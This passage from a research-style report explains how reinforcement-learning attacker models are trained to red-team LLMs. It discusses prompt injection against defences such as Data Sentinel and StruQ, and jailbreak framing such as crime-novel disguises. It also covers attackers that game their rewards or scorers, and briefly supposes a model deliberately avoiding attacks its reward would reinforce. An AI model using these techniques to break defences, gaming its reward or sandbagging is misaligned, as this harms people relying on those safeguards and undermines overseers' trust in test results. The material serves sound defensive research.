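as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows. The first term covers groups in which everything fails and the second those in which everything succeeds. With p at 1 per cent and G at 12, the first term is about 0.89, so only about 11 per cent of groups contain a success.

The bank runs fifty rounds of 48 attacks, or 2,400 in total. If it used all-or-nothing rewards and its attacker succeeded 1 per cent of the time, about 62 per cent of the rounds would contain no success and leave the attacker unchanged. The attacker would have about 24 successes to learn from in the whole run. With a success rate of one in 10,000, about 79 per cent of complete runs would end without any success. Those runs would not change the attacker, so its low score would be that of an untrained model.

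The attacker neglects this reward because it never earns it. The training works, but every attempt scores the same, so it has no better attempts to reinforce. Nothing would change if the bank's judge rewarded some other thing the attacker never manages. But if the judge rewarded something the attacker already does occasionally, such as writing in French, the attacker would probably learn it quickly.

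Groups with identical rewards are also common outside red teaming. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) reports that they made up as much as 90 per cent of a training batch. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that the share of problems on which every attempt failed correlated strongly with worse performance (r = −0.86). But a weaker model also fails more problems, so the correlation can't show how much damage the lost signal does.

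Better algorithms do not always help when a model never earns a reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four training methods on a path-finding task that the starting model never solved. None of the four earned any reward, including two that ran about five times longer than the others. Those two estimated the value of intermediate steps by continuing from each one many times and counting how often the attempt succeeded, so they had no measure of progress when every attempt failed. On a smaller version of the task, which the starting model sometimes solved, all four methods succeeded.

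### A defence that seemed to hold until midway

A long flat stretch at the start of training may therefore mean that the attacker has not yet found anything to learn from. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues describe an example in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They attacked twelve published defences with several methods, including reinforcement learning, and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. For most of the defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

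One of the twelve, Data Sentinel, protects a model against prompt injection. Before the model processes a text, Data Sentinel gives the text to a second model and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the second model fails to repeat the key, the defence flags the text as containing instructions. An attacker must both get past this check and make the main model do a different task from the one its user asked for, such as classifying spam instead of judging whether a text is positive or negative.

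The attacker worked in sessions of five attempts. After each attempt it received the target's output and a score, then revised its text, and the best of the five scores counted for the session. It ran 32 sessions for each example, and group-relative training compared them. The graded score combined how readily the main model would produce the attacker's answer with how readily the second model would still produce the key.

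At first the attacker wrote simple injections that the defence rejected at once, so the attacker's scores were all low. About midway through training, it found a few injections that got partly through. It then improved quickly and settled on an attack that exploited details of the defence. By the end, the hijacked model performed the attacker's task with more than 80 per cent accuracy, comparable to that of a model with no defence.

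Nasr and colleagues report that scores rose more smoothly against the other defences, so an early plateau isn't typical. But a tester who had stopped a third of the way through the run against Data Sentinel would have seen a flat curve and a low success rate, which would have made the defence look sound. The plateau was evidence about the attacker's search, and the curve gave evidence about Data Sentinel only once that search began to work.

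Refusals do not explain the slow start, since this attacker began as a model without any safety training.

### Learning from rare successes

Attackers that occasionally succeed may still fail to learn from their successes. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to hide instructions in text that another model would read. The target model, Meta-SecAlign-8B, had been trained to ignore such instructions. A judge gave the attacker a reward of 1 if the target obeyed the hidden instruction and 0 otherwise.

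With ordinary group-relative training, the attacker succeeded on 5 per cent of single attempts, averaged over thirteen benchmarks. A fixed template that combined several known tricks did better, at 7 per cent. The attacker's prompt also promised it a lot of money if it succeeded, but that promise was part of the stated objective and was separate from the reward used to update the weights.

Yet training had changed this attacker. Its entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its choices, collapsed while its average reward stayed near zero. Yin and colleagues explain that training reinforced the wording of the few attacks that succeeded. The attacker then wrote more attacks like them and explored less, which made it less likely to find anything better. Eventually its attacks were so similar that they nearly always earned the same reward, and learning stopped. A report that gave only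 the low score would not distinguish this attacker from one that training had never changed.

The second difficulty is that half of the training signal comes from failed attacks, which reveal little about how to succeed. The advantages in each group add up to zero, so if one attack in fifteen succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 3.7 and the fourteen failures together get about −3.7.

Yin and colleagues made two changes. They added a bonus for entropy, which applies only when entropy falls below a set level and grows as the average reward falls. They also multiplied the advantage of each success by

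1 + 4 × (0.5 − r̄)/0.5,

where r̄ is the group's success rate, whenever that rate is below one half. For one success in fifteen, the multiplier is about 4.5. As successes become common it falls back to 1, and the training becomes ordinary again.

With both changes, the attacker succeeded on 87 per cent of single attempts. Without the entropy bonus it reached only 9 per cent, and without the extra weight on successes, 57 per cent. The target was the same throughout, so the difference between 5 and 87 per cent came entirely from the attacker. A tester who had only the first attacker would have reported that Meta-SecAlign-8B resists 95 per cent of injections.

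The comparison does not isolate the entropy bonus perfectly, because the ordinary attacker also had a penalty for leaving the reference model and the improved one did not. Yin and colleagues dropped it deliberately. They split the penalty into two parts,

KL(policy ‖ reference model) = −H(policy) + H(policy, reference model),

where H(policy) is the policy's entropy and the last term, the cross-entropy, is large when the policy writes things that the reference model finds improbable. Minimising the first part keeps the attacks varied, which helps. Minimising the second holds the attacker near a general-purpose model that knows little about attacking. When developers train a chatbot, staying near a well-behaved starting point protects against reward hacking, but an attacker has to move a long way from its starting point to be any use.

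Narrow training can hide a weakness in much the same way. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents handle email, bookings and payments. After training on one of the benchmark's areas of work, the improved attacker succeeded on only 24 per cent of single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. This rose to 52 per cent after Yin and colleagues added more varied training tasks.

### Partial credit and easier targets

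Testers can also make the reward more informative. The simplest way is to use a graded score, as the bank does, so that a target that partly engages with an attack scores differently from one that flatly refuses. Scores can then differ usefully within a group even when no attack in it succeeds. Nasr and colleagues make the same case for attackers that search without updating their weights, writing that a pass-or-fail score makes the search essentially random.

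*AMDKernelVault* (2026), a paper on training models to write programs for graphics chips, reports that giving partial credit for programs that merely compile raised the usable part of the training signal from near zero to about 44 per cent.

A staged reward gives credit for passing an intermediate step. Some of the systems the bank tests have a filter that may block a message before the model sees it. If a blocked message and a refused one both earned nothing, the attacker could not learn to pass the filter. Liu and colleagues therefore give nothing for a blocked message and allow an intermediate reward for one that gets through and draws a reply. The loop can detect directly whether a message passed the filter, so this reward doesn't depend on any attack fully succeeding, unlike the estimates of progress that failed on the path-finding task.

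Timing is also a problem in conversations. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Automatic LLM Red Teaming*, note that an attack over several turns may earn its reward only at the end, which leaves it unclear which message deserved the credit. They split the attacker into two policies. The first chooses a general approach for each turn, such as a persona to adopt, and learns to predict how much reward later turns will bring. The second writes the message one word or part of a word at a time. To reward the second policy, they mask parts of the message and estimate how much each part contributed to the result.

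Another remedy is a curriculum, which starts with easier tasks. The bank begins with detailed goals and releases vaguer ones as the attacker accumulates successes. The chemistry model mentioned above drew part of each batch from problems on which its recent attempts had earned mixed rewards. Yin and colleagues doubt that such methods suit red teaming, because the defence sets the difficulty and testers cannot lower it. They also point out that discarding groups with identical rewards, as some methods do, would remove almost the entire batch when nearly every attack fails.

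But testers can give the attacker easier targets. The attackers of KataGo began with weak versions of the program, and *Climbing the Hill* (2026) applies the same idea to prompt injection by training one attacker against a series of increasingly robust models. It found that the choice of intermediate targets was critical, presumably because the current attacker has to be able to beat each one sometimes. The results in *PISmith* also support the idea more than Yin and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier method, RL-Hammer, trained on a defended and an undefended model together, and it succeeded on 48 per cent of single attempts against Meta-SecAlign-8B, compared with 5 per cent for ordinary training. On one of the harder benchmarks, however, its success rate was only 1 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for Yin and colleagues' attacker. They suspect that learning what works on an undefended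 model steers the attacker away from what works on a defended one.

Partial credit causes errors of its own, even if the judge applies its scale correctly. Suppose one style of attack always draws a hesitant reply worth 0.4, while another gets a complete success, worth 1, three times in ten and nothing otherwise. The second averages only 0.3, so training will favour the first, which never succeeds. As the attacker shifts to the first style, its average reward will rise while its success rate falls to zero.

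The intermediate measure may also have little to do with the final goal. *Learning to Inject* (2026) points out that a target can become more likely to begin a compliant reply without becoming more likely to take the action the attacker wants, such as a particular tool call. Nasr and colleagues saw an attacker exploit such a gap when testing a defence called StruQ. The score measured how likely the target was to produce a chosen phrase next. The attacker raised it by repeating a string many times, which made the target likely to echo the string but revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason. Weak and misleading rewards need opposite repairs, so a tester who adds partial credit to strengthen a weak reward may make it misleading.

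### Attackers trained to refuse

Safety training teaches most chatbots to decline harmful requests. A developer who turns one into an attacker needs it to write the kind of text that this training made unlikely. The model may refuse, or it may write an attack too mild to work on any target.

In the formula, safety training lowers π_ref for the attacks that would work. With β = 0.2 and a reward of 1, an attack that makes up 10 per cent of a permissive model's output would rise to 94 per cent, but one that safety training had reduced to 0.1 per cent would rise to only 13 per cent. In practice, the larger obstacle is probably that the attacker rarely writes the attack, so it rarely has a success to learn from.

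Refusals are easier to train away than mildness. Padmakumar and colleagues gave their attacker −0.2 when their program could not extract an attack from its output, 0 for a properly formatted attack that failed, and 1 for one that succeeded. A plain refusal would normally get −0.2. If a group of five attempts contains one refusal and four failed attacks, the rewards differ, so the attacker learns to write attacks even though none has worked. Even this small penalty can have a large effect. If the advantage is the difference from the mean divided by the standard deviation alone, the refusal gets −2. Adding 0.1 to the denominator, as the bank does, would shrink this to about −0.9. A failed attack gets 0 whether it is mild or bold, so these rewards give the attacker no reason to be bolder until something succeeds.

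The attacker was Qwen3-8B, an ordinary chat model with its safety training intact. Padmakumar and colleagues took the attack goals from garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for known weaknesses. They trained the attacker on fifteen goals, mostly kinds of abusive language, and held out six others, including malware and code that relies on nonexistent software packages. Each of the 36,220 training prompts named the goal, a specific example and a way to disguise the request. During training, a language model judged success using a list of questions written for each goal.

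On the goals used in training, the success rate rose from 33.89 per cent before training to 85 per cent after it, so safety training does not always stop a model from learning to attack. But the detailed prompts had already overcome much of this model's reluctance before training, which gave it many groups with mixed results to learn from. At a success rate of about 34 per cent, roughly 87 per cent of groups of five attempts contain both a success and a failure, compared with only about 5 per cent of groups at a success rate of 1 per cent.

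On the six unseen goals, training raised the success rate from 20.87 to 29.35 per cent. The best attacker trained against a copy of Qwen3-8B reached 37.8 per cent on these goals. The gains on trained and unseen goals are not strictly comparable, because garak's own detectors scored the unseen goals and a language model scored the others. The untrained model already achieved about seven-tenths of the 29.35 per cent, so if a tester uses such an attacker on a new goal, the reward may have contributed little to most of what it finds.

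For some unseen goals, both the trained and the untrained model scored zero. Padmakumar and colleagues traced this to the program that wrote the prompts, which had altered the goals so much that the attacker was pursuing something the detector did not check for. Those zeros are not evidence that the target was strong, and more training on the same prompts would not have removed them. In an earlier pilot, the attacker had learned to make vague requests that a lax detector accepted, which is a fault of the scorer. All the results come from single runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

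Other developers avoid the problem of refusals by starting with a different model. Liu and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with most of its refusals removed, and Nasr and colleagues used a model that had never had safety training. Their results cannot show how much this helped, because the studies also differed in their targets, scorers and amounts of training. Padmakumar and colleagues left the effect of safety training to future work. Measuring it would require training two copies of the same model, one with its refusals removed, against the same target and with the same scorer.

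Until someone does, a low score from a safety-trained attacker is ambiguous unless the tester also reads what the attacker wrote. Refusals are easy to count, but mild attacks are harder to recognise. To check for them, the tester can give the same goals to a model without refusals and see whether its attacks succeed more often. In principle, a model that understood how its training worked could also avoid writing the attacks that the reward would reinforce, and its scores might look the same as those of an attacker that had never found any.

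## Attackers that repeat one attack whatever goal they are given

Training often leaves an attacker producing a few near-identical attacks, which researchers call mode collapse. In the extreme case, the attacker sends the same attack whatever goal its prompt gives. It has still learned a great deal from its reward, and has usually found the behaviour that earns the most under a reward that does not depend on the goal.

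### Why one attack can be best for every goal

Suppose the bank gives its attacker one of two goals: to make the assistant reveal a customer's account number, or to make it promise a loan without a credit check. The attacker knows two attacks. The loan attack gets the promise 80 per cent of the time and never gets the number, while the account attack gets the number 30 per cent of the time and never gets the promise. The bank could use a general judge, which gives 1 for any breach of policy, or a goal-specific judge, which gives 1 only for the breach named in the goal. The average rewards would be:

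| Goal in the attacker's prompt | Judge | Loan attack | Account attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | General | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Loan promise | General | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Account number | Goal-specific | 0 | 0.3 |
| Loan promise | Goal-specific | 0.8 | 0 |

Under the general judge, the attacker gets the most reward by sending the loan attack every time, so reading its goal doesn't increase its reward. Under the goal-specific judge, with both goals equally common, always sending the loan attack gets an average reward of 0.4, compared with 0.55 for matching the attack to the goal.

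A language model usually follows its instructions at least roughly before this training, and a general judge can train that out of it. If the reward r depends only on the attack a, the formula for the best policy becomes

π*(a | g) ∝ π_ref(a | g) · exp(r(a)/β),

where g is the goal. The goal now affects the attacker only through the reference model. Suppose that the untrained attacker, when told to get the account number, sends the loan attack 1 per cent of the time. The loan attack earns 0.5 more, so at β = 0.05 its share rises above 99 per cent.

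Adding a goal-specific judge does not always solve the problem. Beutel and colleagues scored their jailbreaking attacker by averaging the ratings of a goal-specific judge and a general moderation classifier. If the bank did this, the loan attack would score (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4 when the goal was the account number, and the account attack would score (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. The attacker would still get more reward by ignoring its goal. If the bank instead multiplied the two ratings for each attempt, the loan attack would score 0 and the account attack would still average 0.3.

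When Beutel and colleagues averaged these two ratings, the attacker mostly pursued the moderation classifier's rating and achieved its assigned goal in at most 15 per cent of attempts. They did not see this problem in their prompt-injection task, where the goal-specific judge was the only measure of success. They mention multiplying the two ratings as an alternative, and they did multiply the other terms of their reward.

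### Following every goal in the same way

An attacker can also pursue each goal it is given but use nearly the same approach every time. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker at Microsoft with a reward that did depend on the goal. It almost always presented its request as material for a thriller or crime novel, whether the goal concerned identity theft or a false news story. Such an attacker leaves most other approaches untested, whereas one that disregards its goals may leave some harms untested, however many styles it uses.

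Chris Tava, also at Microsoft, measured the loss of variety in three training runs. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacker wrote sixteen attacks on each of 96 goals before every update and earned a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Tava compared the attacks using their embeddings, which are numerical representations that place similar texts close together. After 24 updates, the average distance between attacks on the same goal had fallen by 37 to 39 per cent. The attacks also grew longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, but the distance still fell by about 30 per cent when Tava compared attacks of similar length. Over the same 24 updates, the share of goals on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded rose from at most 4 per cent to between 58 and 85 per cent.

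The target in these runs was also learning from the attacks that had beaten it, so it might have forced the attacker to narrow by learning to resist its other attacks. In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava froze the target and found that the attacker narrowed sooner. By the end, it had lost about as much variety as an attacker facing a target that kept learning. Halving the attacker's learning rate delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it.

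Attacks on different goals also became more alike, but they were still less alike than attacks on the same goal. This is consistent with an attacker that still writes about its assigned goal but uses the same framing for every goal.

A slightly higher success rate seems to be enough to make an attacker repeat one attack. When both models were learning, one four-word opening eventually accounted for 83 to 88 per cent of the attacker's training attacks. Late in training, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the others.

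The group-relative update helps explain why. If 85 per cent of attacks use the common opening, the average reward is about 0.605 and the standard deviation about 0.49. An attack with any other opening then has an average advantage of roughly

(0.52 − 0.605) / 0.49 ≈ −0.17.

Tava recorded values between −0.12 and −0.18 at a similar stage. An attack can therefore succeed more often than it fails and still become less probable, because the attacks around it do slightly better. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. Each condition had a single run, and Tava did not change the reward to see whether the narrowing would stop. An attacker that repeats one framing may also get better at it, which would account for part of the ten-point difference.

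### Rewards for novelty

Attackers have had this problem since the method was introduced. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker using a classifier of harmful replies as its reward. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the resulting attackers as effective but limited in the range of attacks they covered. Beutel and colleagues' older-style attacker was their own version of this method, and its attacks had almost no variety.

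Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, suggest two reasons. Training keeps reinforcing the attacks that work until the attacker produces little else, and nothing in the reward encourages it to look for new ones. A larger penalty for leaving the reference model does preserve variety, but they found that it made the attacks much less effective. They changed the quantity to maximise to the expected value of

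R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E · log π(x | z) + Σ λ_i · B_i(x),

where z is the attacker's prompt, x is the attack and R(y) is the score for the target's reply y. The third term is an entropy bonus, which pays more for attacks that the policy itself finds improbable. The last contains two novelty rewards. One falls as the attack shares more word sequences with earlier attacks, and the other falls as its embedding comes closer to theirs. An attack therefore loses value as the attacker repeats it.

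In Hong and colleagues' first test, the attacker added a few words to unfinished film reviews so that GPT-2, a small language model, would continue them with toxic text. The novelty rewards made the attacks much more varied, while the share of toxic replies stayed about the same as under ordinary training. Against models that follow instructions, the new attacker produced more varied attacks and also drew a larger share of toxic replies. The researchers argue that it found stronger attacks because it explored more widely.

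The same novelty rewards reduced the attacker's success rate more when Beutel and colleagues tried them against GPT-4 Turbo. It averaged 69 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for ordinary training, and varied greatly between runs. The attacker also achieved its assigned goal only 1 per cent of the time. This is expected, because the novelty terms don't depend on that goal. They reward the attacker for finding new ways to cause any harm that the classifier detects.

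Some reward for variety may still be necessary. When *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed the diversity term from its reward, the attacker produced only a very narrow set of prompts. One published example repeats the same two words over and over.

### Separate goals and repeated attempts

Beutel and colleagues got variety partly by varying the attacker's goals, which is easier than finding different attacks. A language model can list hundreds of things a target should not do, even if it can't produce attacks that make the target do them. For the prompt-injection task, they asked a language model for random goals. For jailbreaking, they had it write 5,000 training goals and 654 test goals based on recorded conversations in which people had tried to get harmful replies from a chatbot. The attacker received each goal along with an example attack that usually failed.

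The reward for attacks that resemble the example helps make attacks differ between goals, because the examples differ. In a comparison with one run per version, this reward increased variety much more than the goal-specific judge did. Without it, the attacker behaved much like one given no goals, because the judge had little influence on its attacks.

The attacks still shared a style, so Beutel and colleagues had the attacker make several attempts at each goal. After each attempt, the attacker learned whether it had succeeded and whether it had been too similar to earlier ones. From the second attempt onwards, its reward included

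R_div = 1 − max sim(style(p_t), style(p_T)),

where p_T is the latest attack, p_t is any earlier attack in the sequence, and sim is the similarity of their embeddings. Taking the maximum means that the attacker must move away from every earlier attempt, including the closest. To isolate style, the researchers found the directions in which the embeddings of the goals varied and removed those directions from the embedding of each attack. Changing the subject should then earn little, while a change of tactics should still count.

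Their jailbreaking results, averaged over ten attempts at each goal and three training runs, show what the extra variety cost:

| Attacker | Style diversity (higher is more varied) | Success by the moderation classifier | Success on the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Novelty rewards | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Goals and examples, single attempts | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
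| Goals and examples, repeated attempts | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| Repeated attempts, rewarded for style | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

The full method produced much more varied attacks, but its success rate, as judged by the classifier, was 17 percentage points lower. The true difference could be quite different, since success rates varied considerably between runs. It also depends on how the tester counts success. If a goal counts as broken when the best of ten attempts succeeds, ordinary training and repeated attempts both reached 100 per cent.

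Training the attacker on repeated attempts increased the variety of its attacks but reduced its success on the assigned goal from 15 to 3 per cent, as the last column shows. The classifier does not detect this drop. Beutel and colleagues attribute the low figures in general to the difficulty of satisfying both judges, but that does not explain the drop. Perhaps drifting away from the goal was an easier way for the attacker to differ from its earlier attempts.

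In the prompt-injection task, where drifting from the given goal earned no reward, repeated attempts raised the success rate from 32 to 42 per cent. Rewarding differences in style lowered it to 35 per cent. The untrained attacker succeeded 2 per cent of the time.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

An attacker that maximises its reward should always send its best attack, even if several others are nearly as good. Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the attacker should instead learn to sample attacks in proportion to their reward. Suppose three attacks succeed 60, 50 and 30 per cent of the time. A maximiser sends only the first and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A proportional sampler uses all three, sending them 43, 36 and 21 per cent of the time, and succeeds 50 per cent of the time.

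Proportional sampling wastes many more attempts on weak attacks when good ones are rare. With one attack that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and a thousand that each succeed 1 per cent of the time, a proportional sampler would choose the good one in only about 6 per cent of attempts. Designers can favour the better attacks by raising the reward to a power before sampling. Cubing it would give the good attack more than 99 per cent of the attempts. The exponential in the formula for the best policy has a similar effect, and at the small values of β that developers use, it favours the best attack so strongly that the policy rarely chooses any other.

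Proportional sampling also does not make an attacker follow its goal. Under the bank's general judge, an attack earns the same reward whichever of the two goals the attacker is given, so the attacker would send the same mixture of attacks for both. The method preserves variety among the attacks for a single goal, but the designers still have to make the reward depend on the goal.

### Multiplying by faithfulness to the goal

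Bullwinkel and colleagues made the reward depend on the goal twice, in a score for the attacker's message and a score for the target's reply. A language model, GPT-4.1, judged both. The score for the message is

P = f × (c + h) / 200,

where f is faithfulness to the goal, c is how well the message follows the strategy set out in the attacker's instructions, and h is its coherence and fluency. Each runs from 0 to 10, so P runs from 0 to 1.

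Suppose a polished message about the wrong subject gets 0 for faithfulness and 10 for each of the other two scores, while a clumsy but faithful message gets 9, 5 and 5. A plain average, on the same scale as the formula, would give the polished message 0.67 and the faithful one 0.63, so the attacker would get a higher reward by abandoning its goal. The formula gives the polished message 0 and the faithful one 0.45.

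Adding the scores allows this exchange because a point of coherence then counts the same whatever the message is about. In the formula, an extra point of coherence adds f/200, which is 0.05 for a completely faithful message and zero for one with no faithfulness, so an attacker that has abandoned its goal cannot make up the loss by writing better. An attacker can still trade some faithfulness for higher marks elsewhere, since a message with 5 for faithfulness and full marks otherwise scores 0.5, the same as one with 10 for faithfulness and 5 for each of the others.

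Multiplication can also weaken the training signal, because one score near zero makes the others almost irrelevant. Beutel and colleagues found that this hurt training, so they kept their length term between 0.5 and 1.

The score for the target's reply has the same form,

A = a × (harm + detail) / 200,

where a measures how well the reply matches the goal. A reply that is harmful in some other way therefore earns little. Bullwinkel and colleagues standardise A and P separately within each group of attempts, then add them, with P counting half as much.

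The faithfulness score P is one term in a sum, so an attacker could accept a lower P to gain more from A. This matters less than it did for Beutel and colleagues' attacker, because both scores depend on the goal. An attack that draws out an unrelated harm does badly on both. A heavily disguised attack might look unfaithful to the judge and still obtain the assigned content, and a tester would want to reward such an attack.

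Training raised a 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 23 to 79 per cent on held-out goals from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, when the attacker could send only one message. With up to five messages, the rate rose from 59 to 90 per cent. A separate classifier that played no part in the training judged these attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not train an attacker without the faithfulness check, so their results cannot show how much the check helped or whether it lowered the success rate.

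The product reward did not prevent the attacker from settling on crime novels. A request framed as fiction can be fully faithful to its goal, and if that framing works, switching to another would not earn a higher reward. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the narrow range of attacks also limited what a target could learn from them. When they trained a target alongside the 14-billion-parameter attacker, the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, fell from 19 to 5 per cent. The success rate of jailbreaks from a collection of "do anything now" prompts, which look quite different, fell only from 39 to 24 per cent.

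### Gaming a diversity reward

An attacker can earn a reward for variety without finding any new weakness. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could make its attacks look different by adding arbitrary text, so they reduced the reward for long attacks. The novelty rewards also produced attacks that scored as fairly diverse but looked much the same when the researchers read them.

Diversity measures based on shared words are particularly easy to satisfy. In Tava's runs, attacks on the same goal shared few three-word sequences at the start of training and hardly more at the end, although by then most of them used the same opening. A reward for avoiding repeated word sequences would therefore have rewarded the attacker for rewording one approach. Measures based on embeddings work better, but they are sensitive to length, so an attacker might gain just by writing shorter messages.

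Encouraging randomness has similar limits. Bullwinkel and colleagues adapted the entropy bonus that had helped Yin and colleagues' attacker learn from rare successes, and applied it to the first five words or parts of words in each attack, which set the attack's approach. The attacks were modestly more varied than those of an attacker trained in the same way without the bonus, but their success rate was 73 per cent, down from 84. The attacker now set its requests in documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but the researchers still regard these as one basic approach. A slightly larger bonus outweighed the rest of the reward and made the attacks incoherent.

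A different method, which adjusts the updates to keep entropy steady, did not lower the success rate but added almost no variety. Yin and colleagues' results may differ because their attacker rarely succeeded at first and needed to explore, while this one started with an attack that worked and succeeded less often when it tried anything else.

Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding strategies that differ from those in earlier attempts, which would address the problem more directly than rewarding different wording. A judge would then have to decide whether two attacks use different strategies, and the attacker could learn to exploit that judge's mistakes too.

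## Scorers that reward attacks which did not work

A scorer can reward attempts that exposed no fault in the target, or a fault other than the one assigned. An attacker that learns to produce such attempts is hacking its reward.

Suppose the bank tests a filter that should catch customers' phone numbers in outgoing messages, and tells the attacker to get one particular number past it. The scorer could wrongly credit three kinds of attempt:

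- The attacker leaves the number out. The filter correctly finds nothing, and the scorer counts this as a miss by the filter.
- The attacker includes the number and the filter blocks it, but the scorer misreads the result as a success.
- The filter catches the number but misses a home address in the same message, and the scorer gives credit for any personal detail that gets through. This is off-target credit.

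The bank has to inspect the attack itself to catch the missing number, check what the filter did to catch the misread result, and compare the filter's failure with the assigned goal to catch off-target credit. In the Commonwealth Bank's early tests, Liu and colleagues checked apparent successes by hand and found that the rewards could overstate the number of confirmed breaches.

### Attacks without the required content

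In one of the bank's tasks, the target is a personal-data detector. The attacker receives a value, such as a name or phone number, and must write a text that contains it in a form the detector misses. The reward rises as the detector's confidence that the text contains personal data falls, so the easiest way to earn a high reward would be to leave the value out.

The bank's training loop guards against this by giving no credit to attacks that don't contain the exact value. But exact matching can reject good attacks, such as one that writes a name in mathematical italic letters, which are still readable but which a computer stores as different characters. A looser check, though, might accept a phone number whose last digit the attacker has changed.

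Liu and colleagues compared four looser checks on 800 cases from the attacker's own texts. One turned the text into an image, had a model transcribe it, and searched the transcript. The other three were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8; Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns decisions instead of text; and stored judgements from an earlier language model.

| Check | Missed a value that was present | Accepted a text without the value |
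|---|---|---|
| Earlier language model | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| Transcription and search | 19.0% | 5.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Jev | 3.0% | 2.5% |

Opus and Jev again performed similarly on 1,200 further cases adapted from a public collection. Opus missed slightly fewer values, while Jev accepted slightly fewer texts that lacked them.

Error rates of this size can determine what an attacker learns. Suppose a genuine disguise gets past the detector one time in ten, while a text without the value always does. Under the earlier language model's check, leaving the value out would earn 0.135 on average and a genuine disguise only 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.089, so training would favour cheating. Under Jev's check, the averages would be 0.025 and 0.097, so training would favour the disguise. But these rates are averages over many kinds of text, and an attacker could learn to write the kinds that fool the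 check most often.

### False wins in the bank's logs

The bank used Opus 4.8 to judge conversations. Its scorers for specific policies specify which goal counts and veto a success that the judge attributes to some other failure. The veto works only if the judge correctly distinguishes that failure from the goal. Multiplying by a score for faithfulness to the goal, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did, has the same weakness.

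To find cases of off-target credit, Liu and colleagues looked for attempts that Opus had counted as successes even though its written explanation suggested the target had misbehaved in some other way. They found 274. One of the team read the goal, the success criterion and the target's response in each case, and concluded that none of the attacks had achieved its goal. The team also gave the same cases to Jev, which rejected 223 of them (81 per cent).

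This shows that a strong language model can award false wins, but not how often it does. The team chose the cases because they looked suspicious, so the figure of 274 can't be used to estimate the share of all successes that were false. The search also relied on Opus's explanations, so it would have missed any false win that Opus explained convincingly. One reviewer, who was also an author, made the final decisions, so there is no measure of how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

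Jev's 81 per cent also needs context, since a checker that rejected every attack would score 100. The team also compared Jev and two other models, Laya and CLM-8B, with Opus on a broader set of logged conversations. They tested Laya, a small model, before and after training it on Opus's judgements, and used CLM-8B, a larger model, without further training.

| Model | Agreed with Opus overall | Share of Opus's successes it also counted | Share of its own successes that Opus had counted | False wins rejected |
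|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 80.3% | 66.5% | 98.9% | 223 of 274 |
| Laya, before training | 52.7% | 66.5% | 26.3% | Not tested |
| Laya, after training | 92.3% | 84.0% | 80.7% | Not tested |
| CLM-8B | 69.3% | 90.0% | 66.8% | Not tested |

Jev rejected about a third of the attacks Opus had counted as successes. It rejected the known false wins far more often than that, so general strictness alone doesn't explain its rejections. But nobody has reviewed the other successes it rejected. If most of them were genuine, replacing Opus with Jev would remove the reward for many real successes, and an attacker that rarely succeeds already has few rewards to learn from.

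Laya's 92.3 per cent measures how well it learned to imitate Opus, presumably including some of Opus's mistakes. The figures for Laya and Jev are not directly comparable, because the published rates imply that Opus had counted about 57 per cent of Jev's cases as successes but only about 21 per cent of Laya's.

All these comparisons used stored attempts. Liu and colleagues have not trained an attacker with any of the alternative judges, so the effect on what it learns is unknown. An attacker trained against Jev could find more attacks like the 51 false wins that Jev accepted. The bank's goal generator may also repeat goals that have earned off-target credit, which could make false wins more common even if the attacker did not change.

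### Repetition that raised a score

The 274 cases are individual mistakes by the judge, and Liu and colleagues point out that such mistakes do not prove that the attacker learned to exploit them. In the StruQ case mentioned earlier, the attacker did learn to exploit the score, by repeating a string that the target was then likely to echo.

StruQ trains a model to keep to the user's task when the text it is processing contains other instructions. The usual test is whether an attacker can make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. In this case the attacker could also choose the phrase, and repetition helped because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern.

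The model might well have gone on to print the phrase, but it would have been copying a pattern, not obeying an instruction hidden in the data. A model would probably do the same with harmless repetitive text, with or without a defence. The score therefore accurately measured how likely the model was to continue a pattern, which had little to do with StruQ.

StruQ was weak anyway. Using other attacks, many of which imitated the system's own instructions, the attacker succeeded in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. A tester who trusted the repetition score would have been right that StruQ was vulnerable, but would not have learned why.

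Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping the score close to the real criterion for success and reading the attacks as well. They similarly warn that the classifiers many testers use to detect harmful replies are themselves machine-learning models, so an attacker may learn to fool the classifier instead of the target. Their own score for two of the other defences included such a classifier.

### How an error becomes a learned exploit

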